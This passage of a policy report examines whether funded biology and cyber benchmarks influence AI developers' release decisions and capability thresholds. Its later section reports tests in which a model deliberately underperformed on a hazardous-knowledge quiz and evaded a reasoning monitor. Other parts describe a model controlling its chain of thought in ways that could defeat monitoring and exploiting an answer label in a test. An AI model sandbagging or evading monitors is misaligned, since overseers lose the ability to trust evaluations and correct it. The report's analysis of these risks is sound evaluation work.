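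A team can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task takes, as METR does for some tasks, but this makes the human comparison less reliable. Having models write the new tests would be cheaper still, but when METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

More questions make a score more precise, which helps evaluators tell similar models apart. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger benchmarks. Part of that result is automatic, because a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error in their formula. Extra questions of the same difficulty won't help if models can already answer nearly all of them.

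Continuous scoring, which Coefficient Giving treats as a bonus in proposals, is most useful while models are still failing, because partial credit shows their progress. But someone has to decide how much credit each step earns, and Coefficient Giving lists scoring for long, complex tasks as an open research question. Partial credit also doesn't raise the maximum score, so models can still reach it.

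Keeping a benchmark's questions private stops models from memorising the answers, but the benchmark will still go out of date once models can work them out. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Coefficient Giving asks for private test sets, and the European Commission is paying for entirely private evaluations. Contamination is a good reason to require this, but both funders should still expect to need harder questions later.

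### Faster awards, upkeep and retirement

Funders can shorten the wait for a decision without making the test worse. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which is not specific to capability evaluations, aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. If the AI Safety Fund had decided within eight weeks, a year-long biosecurity project would have finished by about March 2026, nine months sooner than one that began at the announcement. Coefficient Giving reviewed expressions of interest as they arrived, and Anthropic accepts applications at any time, so a team doesn't have to wait for the next round.

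Making funding decisions faster also has drawbacks. The AI Safety Fund had more than 100 proposals to read, so deciding within eight weeks might have required more reviewers. A funder that decides on each proposal as it arrives can't compare it with all the others and has to keep staff available throughout the year. For longer or more expensive projects, the Foresight Institute sometimes pays in instalments that depend on progress, which limits the risk from a bad choice.

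Someone has to run and maintain a benchmark after it is published, and a grant that ends at publication doesn't pay for that work. For each new model, METR sets up access, adjusts the tools on a small group of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger group. Tasks sometimes break during the runs and need fixing, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

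Open Philanthropy has paid for some upkeep. It granted Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, in addition to the $37,000 for SecureBio's benchmark mentioned earlier. Both sums are tiny compared with the $25 million it spent on its first call for new benchmarks. The European Commission's three-year weapons contract gives its contractors more time to revise their tests, and licence fees can also support revisions if a benchmark's builder has paying customers.

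Even a well-maintained benchmark eventually needs replacing. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide when designing a benchmark when they will revise, expand or retire it. Neither Coefficient Giving's 2025 call nor the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call required such a plan. METR's 16-hour warning is a partial retirement of its suite, which remains useful for weaker models.

As a simple threshold, a team could stop offering its benchmark as a way to rule out a capability once the whole confidence interval for a leading model's score is above the relevant human score. This rule is easy to write down, but a team that sells licences would have a reason to delay applying it, so the funder should put it in the grant agreement.

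The funder could also reserve money for a successor and release that money well before models reach the current benchmark's limit. If the replacement takes a year to build and task length keeps doubling every four months, it will double three times before the replacement is ready.

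## Whether funded evaluations affect release decisions

A benchmark can be well built and up to date and still have no effect on which models a developer releases. Its influence can stop at any of five levels:

1. Published: the builder releases the benchmark or offers it to developers.
2. Run: a developer or government institute runs it on a model before release.
3. Reported: the developer gives the result in the model's system card.
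4. Written in: a safety framework names the benchmark, or the developer publishes a cut-off score for it.
5. Decisive: the developer gives the result as its reason for a decision, or a different score would clearly have changed the decision.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework naming six benchmarks that it intended to run on future models before release. In July it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, according to Fortune (2025), although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments. As a result, nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had run the benchmarks.

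### Three funded benchmarks in system cards

The British and American institutes used LAB-Bench and Cybench, both funded by Open Philanthropy's first call, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Anthropic also included LAB-Bench among the tests of biological weapons risk in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI still uses LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA section, which contains laboratory protocols with planted mistakes.

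OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, before relying on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and had 19 scientists with PhDs take the test. It then set an "indicative threshold" at 54%, the score of the 80th-percentile scientist. OpenAI paid for the harder format and the new human scores, both of which the original grant could have covered.

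Cybench, by contrast, was not among the four public benchmarks OpenAI used to assess Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag puzzles, which are the same kind of test as Cybench, because models were scoring near the maximum on them.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, has had the most influence of the three. Anthropic used it to show that Claude had gone from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year. The company described the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

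Outside organisations also run the virology test before release. SecureBio had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filters off. The later version scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test.

OpenAI has also published a cut-off for the virology test, 31%, which is its estimate of the 80th percentile among experts. It rounded this from 30.8%, the score of the expert at the 78th percentile in SecureBio's study of 36 experts. Astra scored 55.8%, about 80 questions above the cut-off.

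That is one of three scores for Astra on the same test. OpenAI also gives 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating a model trained to decline. SecureBio left out the questions the model refused and got 57.8%. All three scores are far above 31%, so how refusals are counted doesn't change the result here. It could for a model near the cut-off, so a developer that publishes a cut-off should also say how it counts refusals.

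| Benchmark | Run before release | Reported | Written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | British and American institutes, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Claude Opus 4; one part, rewritten, for GPT-6 Astra | 54% for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA; an example cut-off of 50% in xAI's draft |
| Cybench | The same institutes, on the same models | Some developers' reports, but not GPT-6 Astra's | Named by xAI until at least December 2025; an example cut-off of 30% in its draft |
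| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI | 31% at OpenAI; named by xAI until at least December 2025, with an example cut-off of 15% in its draft |

### The cut-offs that xAI proposed and dropped

xAI came closest to making scores on public benchmarks binding. In its draft *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) wrote that its safeguards would be adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". eWeek reported that the company released a framework in response to the findings of the virology test's researchers. If so, a funded benchmark helped bring a safety framework into existence.

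But the thresholds in the draft were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for the virology test, and xAI left the real numbers for a later edition. The examples were strict. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and the best models at the time scored 35.4%, so a Grok model held to 15% would have had to fail or refuse many questions that others could answer, which would probably have made it much less useful to scientists. xAI also allowed itself to release a model that exceeded a threshold if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

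xAI had promised a new edition within three months, and it took six. In August, xAI (2025) still named the virology test and Cybench, but it had removed the example cut-offs and LAB-Bench. Its one numerical limit for biology and chemistry was that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a private set built with SecureBio. An outside group had therefore helped to write a test with a real pass mark. However, the limit measures whether the safeguards block dangerous questions, and a model could pass it however much it knew.

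xAI (2025) kept this limit in its December edition and repeated that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. By June 2026 it had dropped that plan. The framework in effect since 30 June, from xAI (2026), names no benchmark and gives no numerical cut-off. xAI now bases its final decision partly on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

Outsiders now have less to hold xAI to than they did in 2025. The company may have had a good reason for the change, since models had saturated some of the old tests and a company shouldn't have to keep using a bad benchmark just because it's in its policy. But xAI could have replaced the old tests with better ones and published new limits.

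The two 2025 editions also contain a rare example of a decisive outside result. xAI wrote that independent assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. It gave this as its reason for relying on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, rather than adding stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. xAI published neither the assessor's name nor the scores, so outsiders could not check whether the test was hard enough to justify that decision.

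### Precaution in the biology decisions

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The evidence for this decision came from both outside and inside the company. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench and a multimodal virology test, apparently SecureBio's. It also ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, had experts question the model, and tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past screening.

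Anthropic could apply the safeguards without any of these results showing that Opus 4 was dangerous. Ho and Berg quote the company's explanation that the safeguards were "a precautionary and provisional action" and that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Outside benchmarks probably contributed to that doubt, since higher scores were less reassuring, but there is no evidence that any single benchmark was decisive. Anthropic's staff had to judge when the remaining doubt was too large.

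OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. The best-documented outside work on that product concerned its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and met the company roughly once a week, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's account. Such testing can show whether a High model is safe enough to release, but not whether it should be rated High.

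OpenAI was still treating its models as High on a precautionary basis when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Origin | Cut-off | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
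| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI, from scientists' own protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct, but on only two using the raw scores. OpenAI publishes no rule for how many tests a model must pass to count as High, and it also considers red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory trials. The virology result supported the decision, but OpenAI might well have reached the same conclusion without it.

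That could soon change, because OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. It would then be left with the virology test, on which Astra is well above the cut-off, and ProtocolQA, on which Astra is below it. Both come from outside funding programmes. OpenAI would have to explain which it trusts more, or pay for a better test.

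Once a company has turned on its safeguards, a higher score on the same test changes little. OpenAI would have treated Astra the same whether it got 40% or 80% of the virology questions right. Evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary would matter more, and OpenAI says that further laboratory trials might lead it to reconsider. It hasn't lowered Astra's classification in response to the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit to novices. That seems right, because the trial was small and tested much older models.

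### A decision that followed from cut-offs

The Astra card links scores to a decision most clearly for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers helping experts develop new and highly dangerous threats. OpenAI used four tests of biological design. Dyno Therapeutics developed one, and the other three use unpublished data from Velocity Bio and other scientific collaborators.

In the Dyno test, the model must predict how well altered versions of a virus shell will package their genetic contents. OpenAI set the cut-off at a correlation of 0.600 between the predictions and measurements. Astra reached 0.528, and a simple protein model reached 0.288. In another test, the model had to predict which newly described bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. The cut-off was 0.75 on a composite scale. Astra scored 0.42, and a version without refusal training scored 0.45.

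OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model missed the cut-off on all four tests. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three newest tests, it set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Outsiders therefore influenced the decision by helping to set cut-offs as well as by supplying the tests.

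OpenAI also described a fault in one of the tests it was replacing. The model was supposed to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one was correct from the phrase "single_true" in a setting of the test environment. The test counted towards a threshold, so an evaluator's careless label could have affected how OpenAI classified a model.

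These tests were more influential than LAB-Bench or Cybench because they were designed for one company's specific threshold. They are also much harder for outsiders to check, since the data are unpublished and OpenAI chose the cut-offs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

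Public benchmarks gave OpenAI little help in locating that line. Astra's very high scores show that it is a strong hacker, but not whether it can break into a well-defended system on its own. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated this result, because in one task the model used a different published flaw that it recalled. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts.

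In a test, OpenAI's own specialists gave Astra a goal and basic tools, supervised it for safety and offered no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a new flaw in a well-defended operating system and used it to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

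The outside evidence was more mixed. The evaluation firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each source. On the published evidence, the internal tests match the definition of Critical most closely, and Irregular's results alone could have supported a lower classification. OpenAI's choice of the more worrying reading is some evidence that developers don't always interpret results in their own favour, although the company still released the model.

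Over the summer, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and tightened its internal controls before it had a final answer. It paused any work that did not meet the new rules. For the public release, it added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and trained the model to refuse more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI, crossing the highest threshold led to stronger safeguards and a release.

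### Expert judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic relied much more on people's impressions of Claude Mythos 5.1 when it decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of the case relies on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and judged how helpful it was. These testers found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of its own uncertainty.

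MCNAIR's reviewers object to depending so heavily on such labour-intensive work. The newest automated test for CB-2 they could find was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1. Human judgement is a reasonable way to assess a threshold about replacing world-leading specialists, since an easily graded quiz would miss most of what those specialists do. But an assessment based on human judgement is hard to repeat on the next model, and a different group of experts might have disagreed.

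A funder could help without writing another benchmark by paying an independent panel to rate the same conversations, with the model's identity hidden, and publishing how often the two panels agree. Anthropic would still make the decision, but readers would know how much it depended on the choice of experts.

Tests mattered even less when Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based that decision on its expectations about future models, so no funded benchmark could have been decisive.

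### What follows from a result since February 2026

Under Anthropic's original policy, an outside team could argue that its test showed a model had crossed a capability threshold, and that Anthropic therefore had to apply the matching safeguards, or pause if they weren't ready.

The February 2026 rewrite loosened that link. Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for models at CB-1, so a positive result there has much the same practical effect as before. For more severe capabilities, a result is now mainly evidence in an argument about overall risk, and the old promise to pause no longer applies.

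The new approach can also lead to more caution than the policy requires. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the rewritten policy, only to partners who would use it for defensive cybersecurity. The company restricted the model because of its hacking ability, although the policy did not require this.

Releasing a model is also less of a yes-or-no decision than it used to be. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A worrying score on a biology test can therefore affect who gets which version, even if it doesn't delay the release.

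Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with an older one. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Comparing models saves effort, and benchmarks are good at ranking them, but a mistake in the older model's assessment carries over to every later model that Anthropic judges to be no stronger.

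Rewording a threshold can also make an existing test less informative. Before May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current wording is about replacing world-leading specialists, which looks like a higher bar, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model could give a competent team a lot of help without replacing the best people in the field, so a benchmark built to detect such help would now provide much weaker evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

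### Unwelcome results

Critics of voluntary testing mainly complain that outside results come too late to matter and that nobody has to act on them. The Astra release gives some support to both complaints.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. Astra followed instructions about how to write that text 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time, did not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no overall claim about whether monitoring would work.

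In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on a quiz about hazardous knowledge when instructed, lowering its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

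This weakens every decision that depends on a low score, including the decision that Astra isn't Critical in biology. Astra underperformed because it was told to, and OpenAI has not found that it does so on its own initiative. But a rule based on missing a cut-off is reliable only if the model tried, and OpenAI has shown that it would have trouble confirming that Astra did.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It replied that the best protection is a model that isn't inclined to misbehave, and that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it stays within its limits. OpenAI considers monitoring an extra layer of protection, and expanded it for this release. The company says it won't let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that models are safe. But it gives no figure for that limit, so an outside evaluator who measures the same thing next year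 won't know what result should stop a release.

Outside tests do lead developers to make changes, though usually to safeguards. In 2025, the American government's testing centre devised an attack that worked about half the time and reported the weaknesses to OpenAI, which says it fixed them within one business day. A company can act on a specific fault much more easily than on a finding that its model is too capable. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 found another specific fault, in which the model sometimes began with a refusal and then gave much of the answer anyway. A developer can train against that without delaying a release by months.

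SecureBio's report also goes about as far as outside evaluators usually do. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's ability to help experts with sophisticated planning was still "a critical biosecurity consideration", but did not say whether OpenAI should release the model, what further safeguards would be enough, or what score would have changed its view. Evaluators may have good reasons to leave those judgements to the developer or a government. But if they also avoid saying what would follow from their results, the developer is free to decide what they mean for release.

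Developers' best reason for keeping that freedom is that fixed tests can produce misleading scores. Astra's ProtocolQA score would have been reassuring, ExploitBench was probably contaminated, and one design test revealed its answer format. A company bound to act on any of those scores alone could have made a bad decision. This is a good argument against basing a decision automatically on one benchmark, but a weaker one against stating in advance which results would normally lead to which action and explaining any exception.

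### Tying results to decisions

OpenAI already does part of this. Anyone can look up the 31% cut-off for the virology test before the company releases its next model. OpenAI may change the number, but readers would notice. However, OpenAI has no rule for combining the tests. It could say, for example, that it will apply High safeguards to any model that scores above the cut-off on a test that isn't saturated, unless it publishes its reasons for not doing so. Under that rule, Astra's score on the virology test would have been enough for it to count as High.

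Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, would help most with late results, because they could see scores while a model was still in training and wouldn't have to fit their work into a week. They could also find out whether the people who decided on a release had read the outside reports. This evidence is usually missing when someone asks whether a test was decisive. But if embedded evaluators can only advise the company, it can still overrule them in private, so their contracts would need to let them publish that they disagreed, even if the details stayed secret.

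After reviewing Anthropic's private data, METR thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. This view was more useful than anything an outsider could have concluded from a system card. But Anthropic still made the decision about the threshold, and there is no public sign that METR's view determined it.

Laws can make parts of a framework harder to ignore, but so far they leave most choices about tests to developers. California's act defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to in one incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That definition doesn't specify which test a developer should run or what score is too high. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with the act and its June 2026 edition around the EU's code of practice, and it still removed every named benchmark. If a framework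 promises only an overall judgement, a regulator enforcing it can check only that the company made one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document covering the company's legal duties. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California's act and the EU code, including input from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. An outside benchmark could therefore matter a lot in OpenAI's own process without appearing in anything the company has to show a regulator.

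The EU code's terms on access and time for outside evaluators make it more likely that someone runs a funded test before release, but they don't make the result decisive. The European Commission's private evaluations could be decisive, because the Commission can act on the results without the developer's agreement.

Publicity also gives companies that care about their reputation a reason to invite evaluators in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of outside testers. It also moves xAI from fourth place overall to seventh, with a failing grade. But a developer could earn credit for working with evaluators while ignoring what they find.

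Funders have more influence before they award a grant than after the benchmark is finished. They could ask applicants for a letter from at least one developer or government institute stating who will run the test, on which kind of model, and where the results will appear. The letter should also state which scores would lead the developer to add safeguards, or what else the developer would need to know first. No developer would sign for some good proposals, so a funder might require the letter only for its largest grants. The funder would still learn from a refusal, before spending the money, that the benchmark might be published but never used.
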